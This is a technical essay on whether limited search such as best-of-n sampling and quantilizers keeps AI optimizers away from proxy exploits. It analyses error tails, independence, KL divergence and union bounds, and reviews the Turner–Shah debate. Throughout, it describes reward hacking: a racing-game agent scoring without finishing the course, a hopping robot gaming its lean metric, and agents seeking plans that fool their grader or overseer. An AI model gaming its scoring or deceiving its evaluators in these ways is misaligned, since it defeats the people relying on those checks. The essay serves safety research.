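# When limited search keeps AI optimizers away from loopholes: the assumptions about error tails and independence

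## The objection that limited search is safe, and the model used to test it

Engineers usually train an AI system to raise a number, such as a game score, the share of software tests that a program passes, or the rating that a reward model (a neural network that predicts which answers people will prefer) gives a piece of text. The number stands in for something harder to measure. According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes a worse guide to what people wanted once they optimize it. Some writers on advanced AI extend the law and argue that a powerful enough search for the highest score will end somewhere useless or harmful. Other researchers reply that real systems do not search nearly that hard.

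### Edge instantiation

The usual statement of the worry comes from *Edge instantiation* (Yudkowsky, 2016), an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their designers intend. Yudkowsky wrote that on many problems, the solution that maximizes a formally stated goal lies at an extreme edge of the space of solutions. People would see this solution as a very strange instance of what they asked for, or as no instance at all.

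Suppose designers tell an artificial agent to fill a cauldron, and its score rises with the amount of water touching the cauldron's inside. They have about four buckets in mind, but four thousand score higher. The score doesn't include keeping the floor dry, so the highest-scoring plan floods the workplace. A stronger search finds this plan more reliably, whereas ambiguity in the instruction would explain only an occasional odd result. Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general explanation that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the features the goal leaves out to extreme values.

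Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes how forbidding one bad solution may leave a similar one available. An agent told to fill a cauldron while moving no more than 50 kilograms of material could build other agents to carry the water. Capping the score may not help either. If any cauldron with four buckets of water in it earns full marks, an agent can still raise its chance of full marks from 99.9% to 99.99% by repeatedly filling the cauldron in case something removes the water.

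### The objection

People who raise the objection can accept all of this about the best of all possible plans, but they deny that any real system finds that plan. They argue that the case for disaster concerns a search over all options, while real systems compare a few options drawn from ordinary behaviour, so the extreme solutions will not turn up. For example, a chatbot that drafts sixteen answers and keeps the one with the highest rating has compared only sixteen answers of the sort it writes anyway. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) puts the number of possible token sequences in one of its tests of a reward model at more than 10<sup>2000</sup> (a token is a word or a piece of one). A disastrous top scorer may well exist among them, but sixteen draws will almost certainly miss it.

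Yudkowsky's own account allows for this objection. He rates edge instantiation as much less severe for less advanced agents, and he lists "limited optimizers" among the possible solutions, provided that no stage of their thinking drives toward an extreme. The objection is that present systems already qualify. But Yudkowsky also warned that an agent may move from normal-looking solutions to extreme ones as its options widen, in which case a good record under a small search is weak evidence about a larger one. Both sides can accept this and still disagree about how many options a system compares, where those options come from, and how badly the score misjudges them.

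### Proxy score, true value and error

A simple model makes those quantities explicit. Let V be the true value of an output, meaning how good it really is by the standard the designers care about. Let U be the proxy score, the number that the search or training tries to raise. The error X is the difference between them, so that

$$U = V + X.$$

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) used an early form of this model in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, with a metric equal to the goal plus normally distributed noise. Kwa and colleagues use the letters above. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) apply the same sum to the reward models that rank language model outputs.

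By itself, the equation assumes almost nothing, because X is defined as U minus V. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that U and V must share a common scale, and that V is an idealization, which researchers have to approximate with expert review or with tests that the optimizer never saw. Even a large error is harmless if the scorer overrates every output by the same amount, because it still ranks them perfectly. Error does damage when X varies across the outputs that the search compares.

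Wahi gives a small numerical example in which a system can produce five outputs and the scorer judges three of them fairly well.

| Output | Probability per draw | True value V | Proxy score U | Error X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | +0.52 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | +0.90 |

Output c is the one the designers want. Output e is an exploit, meaning it has a high proxy score but a low or harmful true value. Kwa and colleagues mention a real exploit in which an agent reached a high score in a racing video game without completing the course. A search over all five outputs always returns e, which is a small example of edge instantiation. But outputs a, b and c make up 96% of what the system produces, and their scores are off by at most 0.10. Someone who checked the scorer on a few typical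 outputs would probably approve it.

### Proposals, budgets and best-of-n

The probability column shows the proposal distribution, which is how likely a system is to produce each candidate output before any selection. For a language model, this distribution depends on both the prompt and the weights. The search budget, n, is the number of candidates the system draws and scores before it chooses one.

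Best-of-n is the simplest search of this kind. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) defines it as drawing n independent samples from a reference model, ranking them with a reward function and keeping the top one. If we order the outputs in the table from lowest to highest proxy score, and let F<sub>i</sub> be the combined probability of output i and every output that scores below it, best-of-n returns output i with probability F<sub>i</sub><sup>n</sup> − F<sub>i−1</sub><sup>n</sup>.

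A single draw from the table has an average true value of 0.31. Best-of-8 selection raises the average to 0.68, its peak. The average falls to 0.35 at 64 draws and to 0.26 at 128, which is worse than no selection. At 1,000 draws it is 0.10, because the search nearly always finds e. In this example, then, the objection is right when the number of draws is small.

That favorable result depends on which outputs the scorer misjudges. Wahi runs the same five outputs with a second scorer, which judges four of them almost correctly but gives a score of 0.90 to the worthless output that the system produces half the time. Under this scorer, two draws are enough to cut the average true value from 0.31 to 0.18, so a small search budget does not protect against an exploit this common.

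Even with a moderate search budget, the result depends heavily on how the scorer behaves at the top of its range. Gui and colleagues calculate that at n = 64, about half of the selected outputs come from the top 1% of proposals by score. A fault confined to that 1% barely changes the scorer's average accuracy but can still determine what about half of users see.

### Tails

Real systems can produce far more than five outputs, so a description of the error has to cover how quickly large errors become rare. That is a question about the tail of the distribution of X, taken over outputs from the proposal distribution. Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, draw the line at the exponential distribution. A quantity X is heavy-tailed if

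$$\limsup_{x \to \infty} \frac{\Pr(X > x)}{e^{-\mu x}} = \infty \quad \text{for every } \mu > 0,$$

which means that its tail outweighs that of every exponential distribution, however slowly the exponential falls. Otherwise X is light-tailed. The normal distribution is light-tailed, and so is the exponential itself; power laws such as the Pareto distribution, which often describes wealth, are heavy-tailed.

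The gap between the two classes grows with the budget. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of a million about 4.8. For a Pareto distribution with a minimum value of 1 and a tail probability that falls as 1/x², the largest draws are typically about 38 and 1,200. Thomas and Kwa (2023) explain in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* that a very high score usually comes from moderate amounts of both value and error when both have normal tails, but from one extreme error when the error has a much heavier tail than the value.

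A bounded score, such as the share of tests passed, which cannot exceed 100%, cannot strictly have a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues therefore call an error effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range it covers. In practice, the error's distribution matters over the range the search can reach, since no search reaches the limit at infinity.

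### Independence

Error and true value are statistically independent if the distribution of the error is the same at every true value. Independence requires more than an absence of bias, because a scorer can be right on average at every level of quality and still be far noisier on bad outputs than on good ones. The outputs in the table clearly violate independence, since both large overestimates are for outputs worth 0.40 or less.

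Manheim and Garrabrant make roughly this distinction between two kinds of failure. In regressional failure, the only kind that independent noise can produce, selecting for a high metric also selects for noise. The chosen option therefore falls short of its score, although the goal still improves under their simple model. In extremal failure, selection moves into a region where the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds.

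Independence between draws is a separate condition, meaning that one candidate gives no information about the next once the prompt and the model are fixed. Best-of-n has this property by definition, but a search that revises its best answer so far does not.

### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution P has moved from another, Q:

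$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The unit is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit with base-2 logarithms; one bit is about 0.69 nats. In the table, best-of-8 moves the distribution of returned outputs 1.11 nats from the proposal distribution. Beirami and colleagues proved that best-of-n can move it at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.20 nats at n = 8.

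KL divergence measures how much a distribution has changed but does not measure whether the change was for the better. Wahi shows this with three equally likely outputs, all worthless, one of which the scorer overrates by 1. Moving probability away from the overrated output, until the new distribution differs from the original by 0.28 nats, lowers the average overestimate from 0.33 to 0.15. A shift of only 0.013 nats toward that output raises the average to 0.40. A small KL divergence therefore means that the distribution has changed little, but the change may still be unsafe.

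### Selection and training

Best-of-n selects among outputs sampled from an unmodified model, so a rare exploit stays rare among the candidates however much the scorer overrates it. Training instead adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The adjusted model then generates the next batch of candidates, so the proposal distribution changes during training.

Wahi cautions against describing this as adding new behaviour to the model. A standard language model gives every permitted finite sequence some positive probability from the start. Training can make a sequence likely enough to appear in practice. If a model produces an exploit once in a million outputs, a set of sixteen draws will include it about once in 60,000 attempts. If training raises that frequency to one in a hundred, sixteen draws will include it about 15% of the time, even though the number of draws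 per prompt has not changed. Revising a standing prompt can also change what the model proposes, without changing its weights.

Training can therefore involve a large search even when it samples few outputs per prompt. The reinforcement-learning runs in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) used 16 outputs per prompt, 16 prompts per step and 200 steps, for a total of 51,200 scored outputs. The earlier scores had already changed the model that produced the later outputs. Developers often constrain such runs with a KL penalty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the score comes from a model of human preferences, they maximize the average proxy score minus a multiple of the KL divergence from the starting model.

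Much of the theory treats optimization as picking high-scoring outputs from a fixed distribution. Thomas and Kwa do this too, and they name it as one of two strong assumptions that real training violates. The other is that error and value are independent. The model fits best-of-n sampling closely but training only loosely. Anyone who applies the objection to a trained system has to say whether the "few options" come from best-of-n sampling or from training.

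Five conditions decide how much the objection is worth for a given system:

1. The error has light tails, at least over the range that the search can reach.
2. The error is independent of true value.
3. The draws are independent of one another.
4. The proposals lie far from exploits, so that the system rarely produces one before any selection.
5. The effective number of candidates is small, where that number counts the independent draws from the starting distribution that would reach as far as the actual search does.

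## What the objection must prove, and which conditions each part needs

The claim that limited search is safe can mean two things. The reach claim is that the search will not find an exploit. The selection claim is that choosing the candidate with the highest proxy score still yields good true value, whatever candidates the search finds. Either would be enough to answer the worry about edge instantiation, but they rest on different conditions, and evidence for one often doesn't support the other.

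In Wahi's example with five outputs, search can usually miss the exploit and still lose true value. At 64 draws, the exploit e is missing from the candidates in 73% of searches, but the average true value has fallen to about half its peak, mainly because the search now returns the overrated output d 65% of the time. Output d is worth 0.40, which is mediocre but not harmful. If we count d as an exploit too, the chance of an exploit per draw rises from 0.5% to 4%, and 64 draws include at least one 93% of the time. Testing the reach claim therefore requires first defining how high an output's score and how low its true value must be for it to count as an exploit.

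### The union bound

Suppose that each draw is an exploit with probability at most q, and let E<sub>i</sub> be the event that draw i is an exploit. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, since the sum counts any overlap more than once. Therefore

$$\Pr(E_1 \cup \dots \cup E_n) \le \Pr(E_1) + \dots + \Pr(E_n) \le nq.$$

This is the union bound. Once we fix the set of exploits, the proxy score does not appear in the bound, so neither the tail of the error nor the relation between error and true value matters.

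The bound doesn't need independent draws either. If the draws are independent, the exact chance of at least one exploit is 1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>, which is very close to nq while nq is small. Draws that tend to repeat one another give a lower chance, which falls to q if all n draws are copies of the first. The chance is highest, at nq, when no two draws are ever exploits together.

For an exploit that turns up once in a million draws, the numbers are as follows.

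| Draws n | Bound nq | Chance of at least one exploit, independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.000016 | 0.000016 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.00995 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | practically 1 |

Sixteen draws are safe by almost any standard, and 10,000 may be acceptable if the exploit is only a nuisance. At a billion draws the bound still holds, but it is useless because it equals 1,000 and a probability can't exceed 1. A search that large will turn up about a thousand exploits.

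The argument depends on each draw's chance of hitting a loophole staying at or below q. Best-of-n meets this condition because every candidate comes from the same model with the same prompt. A search that keeps revising its best answer may not, since the tenth revision of a high-scoring draft comes from a different distribution than the first draft. In that case, the sum of the separate chances replaces nq as the upper bound. If the chance starts at one in a million and doubles with every draw, the sum over sixteen draws is 6.6%, about 4,000 times the figure for a constant chance. Training on the proxy score can raise the chance in the same way.

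### Many tasks and uneven risk

A deployed system searches again for every request. Over T tasks with n draws each, the bound becomes Tnq. With q at one in a million and sixteen draws per task, the chance of drawing any exploit in 1,000 tasks is at most 1.6%. Over a million tasks, the expected number of exploits among the candidates is 16, and the chance of drawing none is about one in nine million if the draws are independent. At least one user is then almost certain to be unsafe, even though any given user is almost certainly safe. To keep the chance of any exploit in a million such tasks below 1%, the bound requires q to be no more than about 6 in 10 billion, and nobody can establish a rate that low by reading a few thousand outputs.

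An average rate can also hide risk that is concentrated in a few prompts. Suppose that one prompt in a million makes the system produce an exploit every time, and that no other prompt ever does. The average q is again one in a million, but limiting the search doesn't protect a person who types that prompt, because a single draw produces the exploit. Someone who wants to cause trouble will look for that prompt. Applying the union bound to the average q protects the average user, but protecting every user requires a bound on q for the worst prompts.

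### The n-fold cap on probability and harm

The union bound treats all exploits as equally bad. Applying it to one output at a time gives a result that can weigh them. Let p(y) be the probability that a single draw is the output y. A search can return y only if y is among its candidates, so the probability p<sub>n</sub>(y) that a search with n draws returns y satisfies

$$p_n(y) \le n\,p(y).$$

No output becomes more than n times as likely as before. The exact formula of Beirami and colleagues gives the same cap for best-of-n, because F<sub>i</sub><sup>n</sup> − F<sub>i−1</sub><sup>n</sup> equals F<sub>i</sub> − F<sub>i−1</sub> times a sum of n terms, each at most 1.

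In Wahi's example, best-of-8 makes the exploit e 7.9 times as likely, output d 6.8 times and the good output c 3.5 times, while a and b become less likely. The increases for the outputs at the very top of the ranking are close to the maximum possible, a factor of 8.

Now let h(y) be the harm that output y does, with zero as the minimum. Multiplying both sides by h(y) and adding up over all outputs gives

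$$\sum_y p_n(y)\,h(y) \le n \sum_y p(y)\,h(y),$$

so expected harm per search is at most n times the expected harm of a single draw. This holds for every rule that returns one of its n candidates, including a rule that always picks the most harmful one. The guarantee therefore survives a very bad scorer. For the same reason it can't tell anyone whether the scorer is doing any good.

### Quantilizers

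Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed a kind of agent called a quantilizer around a cap of this sort. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as the actions people would take. It ranks those actions by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, choosing from the top 10% does on average at most 10 times as much harm as drawing from the trusted distribution, and choosing from the top 1% does at most 100 times as much. These limits hold because restricting a distribution to a slice with total probability 1/M multiplies the probability of anything inside the slice by M.

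When M = n, a quantilizer and best-of-n have the same cap on how much more likely they can make any output, but the quantilizer's outputs rank higher on average. A quantilizer that picks from the top sixteenth returns, on average, an output at the 97th percentile of the proxy ranking, compared with the 94th for best-of-16. More importantly, the quantilizer's cap can stay fixed as engineers add computing power, while best-of-n's cap rises with every extra draw. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proposes an alternative to best-of-n that is effectively a quantilizer. It draws N candidates and returns a random one from the top N/M. With 1,600 draws and M = 16, it returns one of the best hundred and makes no output more than 16 times as likely, whereas best-of-1,600 can make an output 1,600 times as likely.

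Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a version of Taylor's guarantee that shows what it takes for granted. Let k be an upper limit on the average error under the trusted distribution, and let c be the most by which the proxy score ever underrates an output. In the notation used here, the quantilizer's average true value satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[V] \ge \mathbb{E}[U] - Mk - (M-1)c.$$

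If the proxy never underrates anything, c is zero, and a top-10% quantilizer loses at most 0.1 from an average error of 0.01. If the designers know only this, no other strategy has a better worst case. But if the proxy can underrate outputs without limit, the guarantee no longer holds, because large underestimates on ordinary outputs could cancel huge overestimates on rare ones and keep the average error small.

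Carey also trained quantilizers on human demonstrations of three simulated tasks. In one, a hopping robot's proxy score was how far it leaned forward, while its true score depended on how long and how far it travelled. In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better than an agent that was trained to maximize the proxy and gamed it. Compared with plain imitation of the demonstrations, they did clearly better on the hopping robot and somewhat worse on the other two tasks. One of those two, a video pinball game, was the only task that met the theorem's assumptions. Its result is consistent with the theorem, which limits how bad the outcome can be but doesn't promise an improvement.

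The argument also depends heavily on the starting distribution being "trusted". *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post on building quantilizers out of language models, describes the requirement as being able to sample many times and never hit a bad output. One way to meet it is to ask a model to write as a good person would, but the model may portray someone who only thinks they are good. This problem falls under condition 4, because the cap is a multiple of whatever risk the starting distribution already contains.

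### Rare and very costly outputs

Both guarantees start from the expected harm of a single draw, which can be large even when every output anyone has looked at is harmless. For example, an output with probability 10<sup>−12</sup> that does 10<sup>15</sup> units of harm adds 1,000 units to the expected harm of each draw, yet a million samples would almost certainly not include it. Best-of-16 could raise its contribution to 16,000 units without exceeding the cap, so the cap would not be reassuring.

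A commenter under *Quantilizers and Generative Models* objected that the guarantee vanishes if the hidden cost of an action has no upper limit. That is slightly too strong, because the bound is n times the average cost and so only requires that average to be finite. In practice the commenter has a point, since sampling can't reliably estimate an average that comes mostly from outputs too rare to sample.

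The union bound avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the size of the harm. The chance of a catastrophe in n draws is at most nq, however bad the catastrophe would be. The problem returns when someone has to decide how small nq must be, since a very large harm may require a rate too low for any test to confirm.

Repetition weakens the cap further if the outputs of separate tasks do harm only in combination. When harms add up, T tasks multiply the total by T, and the n-fold cap still holds. But when harm depends on a particular sequence of outputs, the probability of that sequence can rise n-fold at every step, so over ten tasks best-of-16 could make it 16<sup>10</sup>, or about a trillion, times as likely. MIRI reported that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A commenter under *Explained simply quantilizers* gives the example of daily stock trading, where errors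 that are correlated from day to day can multiply into something worse. An agent that runs a separate search at each step of a long task is in a similar position.

### What the KL formula can and cannot support

Researchers often report a search's KL divergence from its starting model instead of its number of draws. To derive the best-of-n limit of log n − (n − 1)/n nats, give each output a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of proposals that score below it. Best-of-n makes an output of rank u about nu<sup>n−1</sup> times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the outputs it returns gives

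$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The integral behind this formula assumes that the search almost never draws the same output twice, though earlier papers treated the formula as exact. When repeats are common, it is only an upper bound. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most return the better one every time, which is a shift of log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and grows without limit. They also proved that if no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. It is therefore nearly exact at ordinary budgets for long answers, which are each very improbable, but can be far off for yes-or-no questions.

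The formula gives 1.8 nats for 16 draws, 8.2 for 10,000 and 19.7 for a billion. Going from 16 draws to a billion therefore increases the KL divergence from the starting model only about 11 times, but increases the expected number of exploits among the draws 62 million times. This alone makes the KL figure a poor guide to the reach claim.

A worse problem arises when someone applies the figure to training. In the earlier case, training turns a one-in-a-million exploit into a one-in-a-hundred exploit. If the relative frequencies of all other outputs stay the same, the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, less than half of what the formula gives for best-of-2. Yet best-of-2 can at most double the exploit's frequency, while training has multiplied it by 10,000. A small KL divergence limits the average log-ratio between the new and old probabilities, but it puts no useful limit on the ratio for a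 rare output.

A developer who wants the cap has to limit the largest ratio itself. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the logarithm of that ratio as the extreme member of the Rényi divergences, a family of measures that includes KL. According to the post *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, an agent that maximizes its score minus a penalty on the largest ratio is a quantilizer. With a KL penalty instead, the best policy multiplies each output's probability by an exponential function of its score, so an extreme score can still increase that probability enormously.

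### When exploits are within reach

Once nq reaches 1, the union bound allows any probability, so it no longer supports the reach claim. The candidates probably include exploits, and probably some excellent outputs too, so the outcome depends on which kind the scorer ranks highest.

The scorer's accuracy on ordinary outputs helps while n is small. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) divides the loss from best-of-n into two parts. One shrinks as n grows, because more draws find better outputs. The other grows in proportion to √(nε²), where ε² is the scorer's mean squared error on single draws. This second part comes from the n-fold cap, because outputs that the scorer misjudges badly may be rare at first, but selection can make them up to n times as common. On a scale from 0 to 1, if ε is 0.01, then √(nε²) is 0.04 at 16 draws and 1, the whole scale, at 10,000.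 The paper also constructs cases in which the loss grows about that fast. Average accuracy alone therefore cannot support the selection claim at large budgets, though many scorers will do better than in these cases.

Sriraman and Block are more favourable to best-of-n. They find that, with a well-chosen n, it is close to optimal for win rate, which is how often the returned output beats a fresh draw from the starting model. Win rate is a sensible measure for many products, but it suits this question badly because a catastrophic answer counts as one lost comparison, the same as a slightly clumsy one. Their bound also contains a term that grows with n times the scorer's error rate on pairs of outputs.

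Beyond that point the result depends on the top of the score range. Suppose that half of all outputs are good, with true value 1, and half are bad, with true value 0, and that the error is independent of value with density f. An output with proxy score s needed an error of s − 1 if it is good and s if it is bad. The odds that it is good are therefore

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{good} \mid s)}{\Pr(\text{bad} \mid s)} = \frac{f(s-1)}{f(s)}.$$

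A high score is evidence of real quality only to the extent that slightly larger errors are much rarer than slightly smaller ones, which depends on the tail of the error distribution.

| Error distribution | Chance that an output scoring 5 is good | As the score grows |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 99% | approaches 100% |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 73% | stays at 73% |
| Pareto, tail 1/x² | 66% | falls back to 50% |

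With the Pareto error, a search of a few thousand draws typically reaches a score of about 50, where the chance has fallen to 51.5%, hardly better than picking at random. Gui and colleagues proved the general version of this three-way split for errors that are independent of a bounded true value.

The independence assumption matters as much as the tail assumption. If the error is still normal but has a standard deviation of 2 for bad outputs and 1 for good ones, the scorer is still right on average about both kinds, and both errors are light-tailed. But an output that scores 5 is now good only 1.5% of the time, because a bad output is far more likely to score that high. Extreme selection can therefore do much worse than a random draw, whereas with independent heavy-tailed error in this example, the quality of the selected output only falls back toward that of a random draw.

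### The conditions compared and the order of checking

In the table, "sufficient" for the selection claim means that a very high proxy score remains evidence of better-than-average true value. With exponential tails, that evidence stops getting stronger as the score rises, so the claim holds only in a modest form.

| Condition | Reach claim | Selection claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Light-tailed error | Irrelevant | Generally needed once exploits are within reach, unless true value has a comparably heavy tail; sufficient with 2 and 3 |
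| 2. Error independent of true value | Irrelevant | Sufficient with 1 and 3; some dependence is harmless, but larger errors on bad outputs are not |
| 3. Independent draws | Not needed if each draw's chance stays at or below q | Assumed by the standard results for best-of-n |
| 4. Proposals far from exploits | Needed; sufficient with 5 | Not needed if 1, 2 and 3 hold |
| 5. Small effective number of candidates | Needed; sufficient with 4 | Not needed if 1, 2 and 3 hold |

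Conditions 4 and 5 must be judged together, because what matters is the product of the exploit rate per draw and the number of draws. A system that proposes exploits once in a trillion draws can safely run a much larger search than one that proposes them once in a thousand. If the product is small, the search will almost never return an exploit, so showing that it is safe doesn't require studying the error tails. The output may still be mediocre if the scorer judges ordinary outputs poorly.

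Someone testing the objection should therefore start by defining what counts as an exploit, estimating its rate q on the prompts that matter, and checking whether the chance stays at q throughout the search. They can then multiply q by the number of draws and the number of tasks, and compare the product with the risk they are prepared to accept. If the product is small enough, a result from Gui and colleagues supports stopping there. It shows that a scoring fault confined to the top fraction δ of the ranking can change the average true value of best-of-n by at most nδ times the range of values. At sixteen draws, a fault in the top millionth shifts the average by at most 0.0016% of the range, however bad its tail.

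If the product of n and q is too large, the defender has to fall back on the selection claim, which requires checking the tail and the dependence. The defender should examine both in roughly the top 1/n of the ranking. A test with 1,000 samples puts only about one output in the region that a search with 1,000 draws relies on. The two should be checked together, because a light tail gives no protection when the largest errors fall on the worst outputs. If either check fails, the selection claim fails at that budget, and the defender has to reduce n or q until the reach claim holds.

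## Which conditions the defenders of the objection state and argue for

People who defend limited search rarely discuss error distributions. They write mostly about which plans occur to an agent, which it drops, and whether it has any reason to look for a plan that fools its own judgment. Their arguments therefore mostly concern condition 4, the distance between proposals and exploits, and to a lesser extent condition 5, the number of candidates.

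### Turner's case against searching all plans

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, made the fullest case in a series of essays in 2022, one of them written with Garrett Baker. He criticized a design in which one part of an AI system, the actor, proposes plans and another part, the grader, gives each plan a proxy score. If the actor's only goal is a high score, it will look for any plan that gets one, including plans that work only by misleading the grader. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of comparable intelligence.

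He illustrates the problem with two children. One cares only about doing what his mother would rate as hard work and good behaviour, while the other cares about working hard and behaving well. At first they act alike. Then the first child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and gives slightly higher ratings to plans that involve the teacher, so he works a little less and spends more time near the gym. Once he is far more intelligent, he discovers that scribbling certain runes on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees makes his model of his mother return a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The second child has no reason to look for the runes because he isn't trying to raise the rating.

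Turner accepts that edge instantiation applies fully to any agent that takes the maximum over all plans. A rich enough space contains plans that trick the evaluator, so each extra plan the agent considers is another chance to accept one, even though the agent can discard plans it rates no better than the rest. A search of the whole space is certain to include the worst of these plans.

Turner denies that real planners search this way. If he is grumpy while considering the second of three research directions, he may wrongly reject it, but he doesn't expect such a mistake to kill him. He thinks the plans he considers involve only "relatively small upwards errors". No other defender comes closer to stating condition 1, but Turner offers this as an impression of his own thinking. It also describes typical errors on ordinary plans, whereas a tail assumption concerns how quickly large errors become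 rare. Someone who compares three options at a time could go years without learning anything about how quickly that happens.

Turner thinks the number of possible actions matters. He expects the problem to be "pretty tame" when an agent picks whichever action its overseer would rate highest and has only a few to choose from. If an action can be three paragraphs of English, he expects a smart agent to find and use seriously harmful ones. A chatbot's answers are at least that varied, so by his account their safety has to come from how the system picks candidate answers.

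### The argument that an agent does not aim at errors

Turner's other argument would apply even to an agent that considers very many plans. For example, an agent that wants diamonds and can think about its own thinking could improve its method of making them, or simulate hostile superintelligences that would persuade it that some useless plan makes diamonds. The agent can predict that the simulation would leave it with few diamonds, so it improves its method instead. Turner concludes that reflective agents with almost any values have reason to avoid inputs that fool their own evaluation.

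This is a claim about motivation. Counting samples can establish that a search is small, but to establish what an agent aims at, someone has to observe what it does when it notices a flaw in its scoring, for instance whether it uses the flaw or reports it.

Either claim can hold without the other. An agent that wants a high score and puts exploits in 20% of its plans has a 49% chance of including at least one exploit in three plans. An agent that steers away from errors, and so proposes an exploit only once in ten million plans, has only a 1% chance of finding one in 100,000 plans.

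The motivation argument works only for errors that the agent can predict. If the agent's picture of the world is wrong about a plan in the same way as its evaluation, it will see nothing to avoid. Turner grants a version of this, saying that someone who controlled what the second child saw could still fool him. He also wrote that we can ask, for any design of mind, which adversarial examples it might run into, with what probability and in what situations. That probability closely corresponds to the exploit rate q in the union bound, but Turner does not estimate it.

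Best-of-n sampling raises a further difficulty because the program that keeps the highest-scoring answer is separate from the model that wrote the answers. A model with excellent values may rarely write an exploit, but if it accidentally writes one that scores highest, the program will keep it, since the program has no values that would lead it to reject the exploit.

Turner also limits his claim to agents that have finished training. He criticizes agents that pursue a grader's output, but he says explicitly that he isn't criticizing the use of scores as rewards during training. He proposes creating the diamond-making agent by rewarding a pretrained model when it collects diamonds. His essays therefore give no reason to think that reinforcement learning is a small search, and anyone who cites them to defend a training run needs a separate argument.

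### Shah's reply and Turner's rejoinder

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that comparing only two or three plans doesn't inherently make an agent safer. The plans are presumably not random, so we have to ask how the agent generated them. Shah assumes that any AI system that does useful work must act on plans that some process has selected very strongly. Suppose that only one random plan in a trillion would complete some hard engineering task. If an agent finds a workable plan within three attempts, its process for proposing plans makes workable ones more than a hundred billion times as likely as chance would. Whatever made workable plans more likely may have done the same for exploits.

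He gives examples of how it could happen. A mother who tries to make her child value hard work might produce a child who values difficult challenges, takes increasingly hard courses, and gets worse and worse grades. Trainers who want an agent to make diamonds might mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones and reward the agent for it. Or they might reward thoughts about making pretty, transparent rocks, which lead to diamonds during training and to enormous quantities of quartz later.

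Turner answered that an agent does not need perfect values. He describes values as influences on decisions that apply in certain situations. Someone who likes candy will still like it after losing one of the thousands of small triggers that make up the liking. A kind man who becomes abusive only in one vacation home can know this about himself and avoid the house. In Turner's view, values direct the search, so no part of the agent searches for their weak points. When an agent instead maximizes a grader's output, one large overestimate anywhere in the space of plans can ruin the result. Turner also asked Shah to argue from the mechanism by which an agent makes decisions instead of appealing generally to selection.

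Shah replied that the worry had always been that training would instil a value with the wrong object, such as pictures of diamonds, which the agent would then pursue with all its ability, and not that a trigger would be missing. He also argued that an agent with roughly the right values still has to defend them against its own search. For example, an agent that runs fleets of diamond factories might find a process that saves energy but adds impurities. It then has to decide how impure a diamond can be before it stops being a diamond. Even a 0.001% saving is large at that scale, so its search for efficiency is implicitly also a search for errors in its concept of a diamond. Turner distinguishes this agent, which may stumble on such an error but wants to avoid it, from an agent that maximizes a grade, which wants to find it. Shah thought that an agent able to reflect on its grader could want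 to avoid errors in the grader too.

Shah is right on the narrow point about two or three plans. The union bound for three draws is 3q, which is small only if q is small. Turner gives a reason to expect a low q from an agent that already has good values. But Shah's examples are about how training produces those values, and the essays leave most of that question open.

### What happens when agents search more widely

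Other readers of Turner's essays asked him about wider searches. One said that when they search more widely for plans, they are more likely to find an especially good unconventional one, but also more likely to find one that fools them into doing something very bad. The same reader asked whether, at some width, it stops making sense to say that such a person isn't optimizing their own evaluations. Turner replied that it still makes sense, because the wide search is a side effect of pursuing something else, and because such a person would not especially want to be handed the plan they would rate highest. His reply answers the question about motive but does not remove the risk the reader described, since the chance of stumbling on an exploit rises with the number of plans considered, whether or not anyone wants to find one.

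Another objection was that an agent that avoids maximizing might lose to a rival developer's agent that maximizes. Turner thought this was backwards, because an agent that considers every plan must also spend effort defending its evaluation against its own search. This is a good argument against considering every plan, but it doesn't rule out considering far more than three. A developer whose product improves with each increase in sampling has a reason to keep increasing it.

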